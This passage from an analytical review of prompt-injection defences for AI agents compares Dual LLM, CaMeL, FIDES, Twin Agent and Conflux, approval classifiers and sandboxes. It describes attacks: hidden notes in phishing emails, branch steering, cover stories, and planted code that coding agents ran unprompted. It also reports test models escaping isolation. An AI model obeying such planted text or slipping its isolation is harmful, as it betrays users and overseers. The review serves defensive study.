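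Tests should use the same configuration that people use. A company whose agents run overnight with automatic approval learns little from tests of Continue in its default mode. People should check a sample of the graded successes and failures by hand. The results should include the date and the name of the attacking model, because a defence can get weaker without any change to its code. OpenAI makes a related point about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

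## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

CaMeL, which Nasr and colleagues did not test, belongs to a family of designs that have untrusted text read by a model with no ability to act, and keep that text from the separate model that takes actions. An injection can still mislead the model that reads the text. The designs differ in how much of that model's output can reach the model that acts.

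Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email, and an analyst tells an agent to check report 4182. If the email is phishing, the agent should quarantine the mailbox that received it, which stops the mailbox from sending anything until somebody has looked at it. The sender has hidden a note in the email for any AI that reads it. The sender might want the report closed as harmless, the finance director's mailbox quarantined instead, or the recipient's messages forwarded to an outside address. If a single model reads the email and has access to all the tools, the note could achieve any of these.

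### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

In the example, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch the report, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and returns only the name VAR2 to the privileged model. To show the analyst the summary, the privileged model refers to VAR2 and the controller inserts the text. The privileged model never receives the hidden note, so the note cannot cause it to forward anyone's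 messages.

Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to pick its answer from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. If the categories are "phishing" and "harmless", for example, the privileged model can use the verdict to decide whether to quarantine the mailbox.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an analyst who pastes part of the email into the request could pass the note directly to the privileged model. In a SOC, this could happen without any pasting if an automatic alert starts the agent and includes the email's subject line, which the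 attacker wrote, in the trusted request.

### CaMeL: a program and a record of where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, points out another gap in the pattern. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. For example, if the quarantined model has to find the recipient's address in the email, the note can make it return the finance director's address instead. The privileged model will then quarantine the wrong mailbox, even though it never read the note.

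Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged model write a whole program before anything opens the email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example with a meeting reminder. An invented version for the phishing report might look like this:

```
report      = get_report(4182)
is_phishing = ask_quarantined("Is this email phishing?", report, yes_or_no)
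mailbox     = ask_quarantined("Which mailbox received it?", report, address)
if is_phishing:
    quarantine(mailbox)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.

1. The first line fetches the report. An outsider wrote the email, so the interpreter tags `report` as untrusted.
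2. The next two lines call the quarantined model, which must return a yes or no and then an email address. Both answers derive from `report`, so both inherit its tag.
3. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for `quarantine`. Suppose the policy requires a trusted address or the analyst's approval. The address in `mailbox` came from the email, so the interpreter stops and asks.

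A better program would take the address from the mail server's delivery record. The policy would then allow the quarantine without requiring confirmation, and the note would not influence which mailbox the quarantine affects.

The note also cannot add a step, such as forwarding messages, because the program was complete before the quarantined model read the email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow paths in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of those paths the agent takes, which they call branch steering. Here the note can change `is_phishing` from yes to no, so the program ends without quarantining anything.

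Garby and colleagues found that the current interpreter can miss a dependency when a program sets a value only under some condition. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to no and changes it to yes if the email mentions a payment. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` keeps its trusted tag, even though an attacker can control its value by leaving out any mention of a payment.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one follows CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained an injection. The coordinating agent then put the resulting summary into its instruction to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated this instruction as a trusted request from its user, so its privileged model read the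 injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. A SOC would have the same problem if a triage agent included a summary of a phishing email in its instructions to a response agent. The remedy is to send instructions and data separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who are constantly asked for approval will start to approve everything. Willison admired CaMeL for relying on established security engineering instead of more AI, but he was nervous about any design that requires users to think about policies.

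### FIDES: labels that combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of Willison's pattern. In FIDES, the planner, which is the privileged model, chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it does not need a complete program in advance. Labels on the data determine what the planner may do next.

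Each label has two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If the first piece is trusted with readers R₁ and the second is untrusted with readers R₂, the rule is

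(T, R₁) ⊔ (U, R₂) = (U, R₁ ∩ R₂).

The symbol ⊔, called a join, means "combined with", and ∩ keeps only the people in both sets. Suppose the analyst and the mail administrator may read the trusted delivery record, while the analyst and the employee may read the untrusted email. A summary of the record and the email is untrusted, and only the analyst may read it.

FIDES checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a quarantine, only if the decision to take it and the values passed to it are trusted. Another lets the agent send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it. The second policy stops the note from getting the mailbox forwarded outside, even if the note has influenced the planner.

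Under the first policy, an ordinary agent could not quarantine anything after reading the email, because the email would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore puts a tool's result in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would make the conversation less trusted. The planner still sees the delivery record, but it sees the variable's name in place of the email.

If the planner needs information about the email, it can query a quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as a yes or no. FIDES adds that type to the label. A policy can then allow a yes or no from untrusted text where it would block a sentence, because a single bit cannot carry an instruction. In the example, the planner would query the model on whether the email is phishing, receive the answer, and quarantine the address in the delivery record.

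In their experiments, Costa and colleagues checked whether the decision to call a consequential tool was trusted, but ignored the labels on the values passed to it. Under that policy, a planner that took the address from the email could still quarantine the finance director. A SOC would need the stricter policy, which also checks the label on the address.

### What separation costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work that Nasr and colleagues used, is also the usual test for these designs. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and later versions have more than 900. The tasks are set in four environments: a workspace with email, calendar and files; a bank; a travel service; and Slack, a messaging service. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places injections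 where an outsider's text would appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks what changed, for instance whether the agent sent the money, so scoring doesn't depend on another model.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without the label policies. The completion figures below were measured without attacks and are unweighted averages across the four environments. The last column counts successful injections against GPT-4o, excluding cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

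| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 | Successful injections, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 42% | 44% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 61% | 78% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 50% | 61% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks for both FIDES and the ordinary agent. FIDES lets the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise block. Tool Filter, a simple defence that removes the tools a task does not need, let through 20 injections, and FIDES without policies did about as well. The best secure configuration, FIDES with o1, still had a task completion rate 23 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's.

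Some of those failures were correct refusals. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. In other failures, the model mixed up variable names or opened untrusted data it didn't need. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that better models make fewer of these mistakes, but no model can complete a task that the policies forbid.

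Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern for CaMeL with newer models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents lowered completion for those two by less than one further point.

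They also divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and zero with the separate channels. The attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL on its own had all passed from one agent to another inside an instruction.

The zero is weaker evidence about the newest models than about older ones. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, so the test could not show whether CaMeL helped it. The researchers also set no security policies, so the test covered only the fixed program and not the check on where a value came from, which is CaMeL's answer to the substituted mailbox.

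### Investigations that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's main drawback for security work is that the privileged model has to write the program before it knows what the agent will find. An analyst who opens a phishing email may find a link to a fake login page, then a login from an unfamiliar country, then a new rule that forwards the victim's mail abroad. Each discovery determines the next step. A program written at the start would need a branch for every discovery that might matter.

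Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this commitment. Some tasks needed another action that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. In others, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for nearby ones, which the program used without detecting the substitution. In an investigation, the program could then judge a mailbox uncompromised based on the previous day's logins.

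FIDES gives an agent more freedom than a fixed plan but less than an ordinary agent has, since its planner can send a query, see a short answer and then choose what to do. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. The actions depend on it in only 5% of the workspace tasks, but in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Most of a security investigation would be work of this kind, so AgentDojo's overall averages probably overstate how well these designs would work in a SOC. A yes-or-no answer is also of limited use for discovering something unexpected, because the planner's query must already specify what to look for.

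### Twin Agent: short hints in place of a fixed plan

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets some free text through but limits its length. Its Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and cannot take privileged actions. Before each action, it may send a short hint to the Safe Agent, which can act but does not read the untrusted text.

Write T for trusted information, U for untrusted information and I for the history of what the agent has done so far. An undefended agent chooses its action A from all three:

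A = π(T, U, I).

The function π stands for the model's way of choosing. Twin Agent replaces this with two steps:

H = πₑ(T, U, I), where the length of H is at most b characters,

A = πₛ(T, H, I).

The Explore Agent πₑ writes the hint H, and the Safe Agent πₛ acts on it without seeing U. The aim is to find a hint within the limit b that brings the Safe Agent's action as close as possible to what the undefended agent would have done. The system prompts the Explore Agent to look at the Safe Agent's history and pass on only the fact the Safe Agent lacks, rather than solving for the hint mathematically.

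Because both agents share that history, a hint can be much shorter than a summary. In the phishing case, the first hint might be that the email links to a copy of the company's login page. The Safe Agent would then search the login records for the recipient's account, and the next hint would be about what it found, so nobody has to plan the investigation in advance.

The design assumes that short injections rarely succeed against strong models. Hu and colleagues report that attacks on the latest models tend to need long passages that gradually persuade the model. They also use a language model to examine each hint and block suspicious ones, and they remind the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted.

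Tests of the design used three benchmarks. One, SWE-bench-injected, consists of 232 real software bugs, and each bug report contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to delete a file or add a secret code to one. Another, DecodingTrust-Agent, supplied 60 tasks involving finance and customer records.

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
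| | Two models with no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent, 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent, 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent, 100 characters | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
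| | Twin Agent, 100 characters | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent, which neither CaMeL nor FIDES has done. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other designs. The two-model baseline scored zero because the model that had to fix the bug received no information about it. Willison's pattern would have let it receive a category. Hu and colleagues also cut CaMeL's attempts at writing a program from ten to three to save computing costs, which lowered its completion rate from about 35%. Twin Agent's average on AgentDojo also includes a large drop on the Slack tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%, offset by gains in the other environments.

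None of the attacks in the table adapted to the defense. For SWE-bench, Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. An attacking model spent 100 rounds per attempt trying to write a hint of at most 100 characters that would evade the detector and make the Safe Agent carry out the harmful command. None of the 20 best hints worked in a single step. The researchers then added instructions to the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, and it did so every time.

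When Hu and colleagues ran whole tasks with both parts together, the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). The hints got past the detector in 57 cases, but the Safe Agent usually checked them against the code and found the real bug. In the failure they describe in detail, the hint presented the attacker's change as a missing piece whose absence caused the bug, rather than as an order. This was much like the cover stories that fooled Canale's log-reading models.

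Rerunning the 11 successful cases five times each produced no further successes, so Hu and colleagues attribute the original successes to chance variation in the model's output. Chance successes still matter to a SOC, because an attacker can easily send many phishing emails and needs only one to succeed.

Hu and colleagues varied the limit on hint length between 50 and 200 characters on SWE-bench. Longer hints improved task completion but made attacks more successful, as expected from the design. They measured completion on only 20 tasks, so each task is worth five percentage points and the best limit remains uncertain. On AgentDojo they tried only the 200-character limit and used no adaptive attack. With limits of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

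Investigating phishing also differs from fixing bugs in how much of the input is untrusted. In the SWE-bench test, only the bug report was untrusted, and the Safe Agent could read the code and the output of its own commands. In a phishing case, many of those outputs would also contain the attacker's text. If the Safe Agent had to rely on hints for all of them, as it does in AgentDojo, it would have less information to check a false hint against.

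### Conflux: limiting what an influenced agent may do

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, take a different approach to the same objection. They let the agent read what it likes and change its plans freely, but restrict its actions according to whose information has influenced it. They call each person or agent that can author information a principal. The system permits an action only if every principal who influenced it has permission to take that action:

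allow action a only if P(u, a) holds for every u in D.

Here D is the set of principals whose information reached the decision, and P(u, a) means the organisation's existing access rules let principal u take action a. If D is empty or contains an unknown author, the system refuses the action. Reading something new can only add principals to D, so it can never increase what the agent may do.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue for putting this check outside the model. The model may see exactly the same text whether an authorised colleague or an attacker wrote it. A fixed rule based only on the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either let the attacker through or block the colleague. Only a record of who wrote the text can distinguish the two cases.

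Conflux in effect turns David C's advice about dropping a model's privileges into a formal rule, and it has the same problem in a SOC. The sender of the phishing email has no permission to quarantine the company's mailboxes, so once the email influences the agent, the agent cannot quarantine them either, even when the email is plainly malicious.

An agent can partly avoid this problem by first doing everything that depends only on trusted records, and opening the untrusted document afterwards or in a separate branch. If the delivery record and an existing detection rule are enough to justify the quarantine, the agent can carry it out before opening the email. If the decision depends on the email's contents, changing the order does not help, and a person has to take the action unless the organisation is willing to let any outside sender trigger a quarantine.

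Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents an agent from exceeding the authority of anyone who influenced it, provided that the system records every influence accurately, which is hard to do. In their example, a compromised gateway forwards a trusted person's message but holds back another that contradicts it. The record lists the author of the delivered message but not the gateway, even though the gateway influenced the outcome.

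They make no claim about how many tasks an agent could complete under the rule. Their AgentDojo runs did not test whether the rule blocks harmful actions, because the runs involved only reading. In a separate calculation with no language model, they applied the rule to 208 legitimate workflows. The rule blocked none when the records showed exactly who had contributed, but it blocked 35, a false denial rate of 17%, when the records listed everyone who might have contributed. A SOC that pulls data from dozens of products probably has records closer to the second kind.

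### A safe action based on a wrong verdict

In all these designs, some model still has to read the phishing email and judge it. Separation keeps the note away from the tools but doesn't make that judgement more reliable. Quarantining Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have protected it from the cover story that Choi and colleagues hid in malware files, because it would still have read the same text.

Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim that their design prevents wrong verdicts. In the passages that Willison quotes, they promise strong guarantees against "unintended actions and data exfiltration" but say that prompt injection is not yet solved. A wrong verdict does not leak data, and it does not cause an unintended action either, because the analyst asked the program above to close the report if `is_phishing` came back as no.

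Costa and colleagues are equally open about the limits of FIDES, noting that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. One of AgentDojo's own attacks tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. They did not count its successes as real injections, because the attack changed the agent's words without changing its actions or leaking anything. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but in a SOC the corresponding attack would make the agent describe a phishing email as harmless, and the same rule would exclude it from the results.

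Costa and colleagues consider the single bit that FIDES lets through, a yes or no, safe enough to pass on because it can't carry an instruction. But if a "no" closes a phishing report, the attacker who sent the email only needs to cause a "no". The restricted channel still allows this attack, which is the one that matters most in security work.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the text the agent finally gives its user. A summary can repeat an instruction from a document, and the user may follow it. The paper proposes auditing the output before anyone sees it. An audit could catch a command copied from an email, but it would have trouble catching a false claim that the email was part of an approved training exercise.

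Twin Agent's length limit also works better against instructions than against false claims, because a false claim that the email came from the company's own security team easily fits in 100 characters.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller, cheaper model as the quarantined model, because extracting data is easier than planning. That makes sense when the task is to find an address. In phishing triage, however, the quarantined model makes the hardest judgement in the process, and the weaker of the two Google models in Canale's test was much easier to fool. A SOC would do better to use its strongest model for this task, or to treat the quarantined model's answer as one piece of evidence among several.

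One result from the FIDES experiments suggests how the other evidence could help. In a banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, so the model judged by the amounts and dates alone. It noticed an unusually large payment and changed the password. Costa and colleagues regard this as a lucky mistake, since the model should have looked at the descriptions, but nothing an attacker wrote in them could have affected the decision. An agent that checks for phishing could similarly start from the delivery record, the results of the mail server's sender checks and the login history.

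The organisation can also let the untrusted answer count in only one direction. If a "yes" from the quarantined model can send a report to an analyst but a "no" can never close one, the note's claim to be harmless won't help the attacker. The agent would then need trusted evidence to close a report, and analysts would have to review the rest. An attacker could still waste their time by sending emails that look alarming. Taking the address from the mail server's record and capping the number of quarantines per hour would at least keep those emails from shutting down mailboxes across the company.

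## Code-review agents, sandboxes and automatic approval

In most agents that search code for vulnerabilities, the same model reads the source files and runs commands to build the program, start its tests and launch scanning tools. Anthropic and OpenAI promote their general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for this work, including on open-source libraries written by strangers. Both agents can run on a developer's own computer, where a command can normally do anything the developer can.

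An engineer who asks an agent to check a downloaded library for security problems can have the agent request her permission before running each command, or let a second model approve commands for her. In either case, a sandbox can limit what those commands can access. Claude Code and Codex offer all of these protections but differ in which ones are on by default.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

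In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. A careful user could catch a harmful command this way, but the prompts come too often for most people to stay careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do not simply agree to everything.

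Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor changed the text of a permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

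Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and the testers had less to lose than a developer working on her own machine. Neither point obviously explains why refusals became rarer as testers saw more prompts, and independent work has found a similar pattern in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had submitted. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

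Many approval prompts would be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, a user who approves a prompt to run a setup script also approves everything inside the script. This is a particular problem in code review, where a stranger wrote the script.

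People who tire of approval prompts turn them off. Of 16 agent users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which lets it do almost anything. One employee had a standing rule that let Codex launch another copy of itself with every check switched off.

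*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may only reflect habit or fatigue. If a tool learned from an engineer's approvals, the data would mostly reflect her wish to get on with her work rather than her trust in the agent.

### A classifier that approves commands

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it worked at its launch in March 2026:

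1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project folder and actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
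4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor an attacker's text could cause the classifier to approve a command it should block. A separate probe scans incoming text for prompt injections and adds a warning to anything suspicious before the agent reads it.

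This design suits a developer's own project better than a stranger's code. If the agent decides to run a script that came with the library, the classifier receives the command but not the text of the script, which the agent has read. By default, the classifier also treats the project the agent is working in as trusted, though in a security review that project may be the code under suspicion.

In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement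 for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands on the user's machine in a sandbox, where they have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary directories. The agent has to ask for approval before it does anything beyond that. In Auto-review mode, these requests go to a second agent instead of the user, and commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review.

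*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have prompted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

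The reviewer denied 99.3% of artificial injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It denied 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, though the OpenAI team considered most of the additional misses minor. Human and automated testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

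In both products, a wrongly approved command runs with few limits, but Claude Code depends more on the approval being right. Its sandbox is off by default, so the classifier's judgement is often the only protection against a harmful command. Codex's reviewer handled about 7% of actions in the snapshot, and the sandbox contained the rest whether or not they were harmful.

### What each kind of sandbox relies on

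A program can open a file or a network connection only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main types of sandbox differ in which kernel handles these requests and what separates it from the host.

The lightest type of sandbox uses restrictions built into the operating system. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent's command still runs as an ordinary process on the host, but the operating system blocks its access to files and network connections outside the permitted set.

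A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running processes. The program's system calls still go directly to the host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share.

gVisor adds a layer between the container and that kernel. It is a program that imitates a kernel and handles most system calls itself, so the code inside has far less contact with the real one.

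A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor helps isolate it from the host. Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, leave out most of the simulated devices of a full one. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda cloud service, can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

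| Type | Main cost | What a flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Very little time; some tools fail | A flaw in the host's kernel can expose the whole machine |
| Container | Little time; safety depends on careful set-up | The same, including other containers on the machine |
| gVisor | Simple system calls take about twice as long; heavy opening and closing of files can take 10 to 200 times as long | A flaw in gVisor exposes limited access to the host's kernel, so an attacker probably needs a second flaw |
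| Small virtual machine | Start-up time, memory and more work to set up | A flaw in its own kernel exposes only that machine; a flaw in the software running it can expose the host |

gVisor's overhead is close to zero for pure calculation. Code review is less favourable, because building a large project can mean opening thousands of small files. *Sandlock* (2026) adds that gVisor can cause compatibility problems with build tools that depend on fine details of how a kernel behaves.

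Starting a virtual machine for every command is also wasteful, since a 125-millisecond start-up more than triples the wait for a command that takes 50 milliseconds. But one virtual machine can serve a whole review, and a single start-up delay hardly matters. The main obstacle to using virtual machines for untrusted code is therefore the setup work, which a company can do once for all its developers.

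The table's order is only a rough ranking. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that microVMs are stronger than containers but harder to compare with Seatbelt, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel and also uses it to enforce detailed rules. Anthropic also cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor. Much depends on the quality of the software that runs the virtual machine.

Poor set-up can undo any of these boundaries, even if the software has no flaws. A container with access to Docker's control socket can in effect control the host. As with CAI's container, an attacker also doesn't need to escape if the keys they want are already inside. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping keys outside and having a proxy add them to approved requests, so that the agent can use a service without holding the key. Isolation also depends on the security of the services reachable from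 inside. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were meant to be isolated during cybersecurity tests reached the internet through an internal package service they were allowed to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Friendly Fire: the code under review attacks the reviewer

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack they called Friendly Fire. They took geopy, a common Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added several files, including a program standing in for an attacker's malware. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. Both ran the program without asking the user.

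The researchers used standard installations on Linux, with no plug-ins or custom settings beyond the automatic-approval mode.

| Agent | Versions | Models | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

The added files misled the agents by presenting the attacker's program as a routine part of the library's security checks. Similar cover stories fooled models reading logs and malware. Claude Code had previously caught a much cruder injection, in which a library's maintainer told agents to delete code.

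The attack was written for Sonnet 4.6 and worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, the newer Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed that something about the added files did not fit but ran the program anyway, so their better understanding of the code did not always lead to a safer decision. When asked directly whether the library contained any injections, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found none.

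The researchers give no success rate and say only that they repeated the attack successfully "numerous times", so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. They also made no comparison with manual approval or other sandbox settings. The attack ended once the program ran, and the researchers did not try to escape from a sandbox, gain administrator rights or move to other machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known use of the technique by real attackers.

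It is unclear how much the attacker would have gained in the Codex case. The AI Now Institute describes the result as code running on the host, but Auto-review keeps Codex's normal sandbox, and a command that stays inside it needs no approval. If the program ran in the sandbox with the default settings, it could have altered the project but not contacted the attacker. If the reviewer approved a request to leave the sandbox, the failure was much worse. The institute does not say which happened.

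When Claude Code runs with the sandbox off, an approved program has the same access as the person who started the agent, including to any keys on the machine. Running the whole agent in a container would limit this access, but the standard installation does not require one.

### The vendors' answer

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, which fell outside the companies' formal rules for reporting security flaws. Neither company appears to have replied publicly, but both already acknowledge the general point in their documentation. Anthropic gives the example of a library's README file (a project's usual introduction) changing Claude Code's behavior in ways its operator did not expect. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the classifier as "not an isolation boundary" and says that adding an isolation boundary gives unattended work further protection.

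At the time of the study, users had to opt in to both automatic modes. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The main argument for the change was that if a typical user catches about one dangerous command in seven, a classifier that catches most of them is an improvement, even if some attackers can get past it.

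Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

Sonnet 5 also ran the attacker's program in Friendly Fire, on versions of Claude Code only slightly older than the one in this test. The zero result here is therefore weak evidence about planted programs. Trajectory Labs designed its attacks to achieve results such as data theft, fraud and phishing, and tuned them against an older Claude model, not the ones it tested. Even for attacks of the same kind, the rule of three applied to 72 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate.

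Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, came closer to measuring how the classifier handles attackers by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never received, which is good evidence that the classifier had not just learned Apollo's examples. However, an attacker who publishes a popular library can reach thousands of agents at once, so a 7% miss rate would still leave many victims.

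### Keep agents away, or change the defaults

The AI Now Institute concludes that an agent should not read untrusted data if it can run code or reach sensitive systems. It considers sandboxes insufficient because attackers could use a planted program to look for a way out, and researchers had already found flaws in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. It also rejects human approval as a remedy, arguing that tired or inexperienced users would approve malicious commands.

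The evidence on approval fatigue supports the second objection. The case against sandboxes is weaker, because Friendly Fire did not demonstrate a sandbox escape or measure how much a sandbox would have reduced the damage. A known flaw in one sandbox is a reason to update it or choose a stronger type. Fooling the agent and then breaking out of a virtual machine is much harder than only fooling the agent.

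In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI agrees that no model update will fix the weakness, but denies that it rules out AI for defensive work. He thinks the mistake is giving one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. Moving the sensitive systems out of the process's reach or using a split-model design would correct this.

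This makes a good case for stricter defaults, particularly in Claude Code. As Anthropic explains in its guide to the sandbox, there are several gaps besides its being off:

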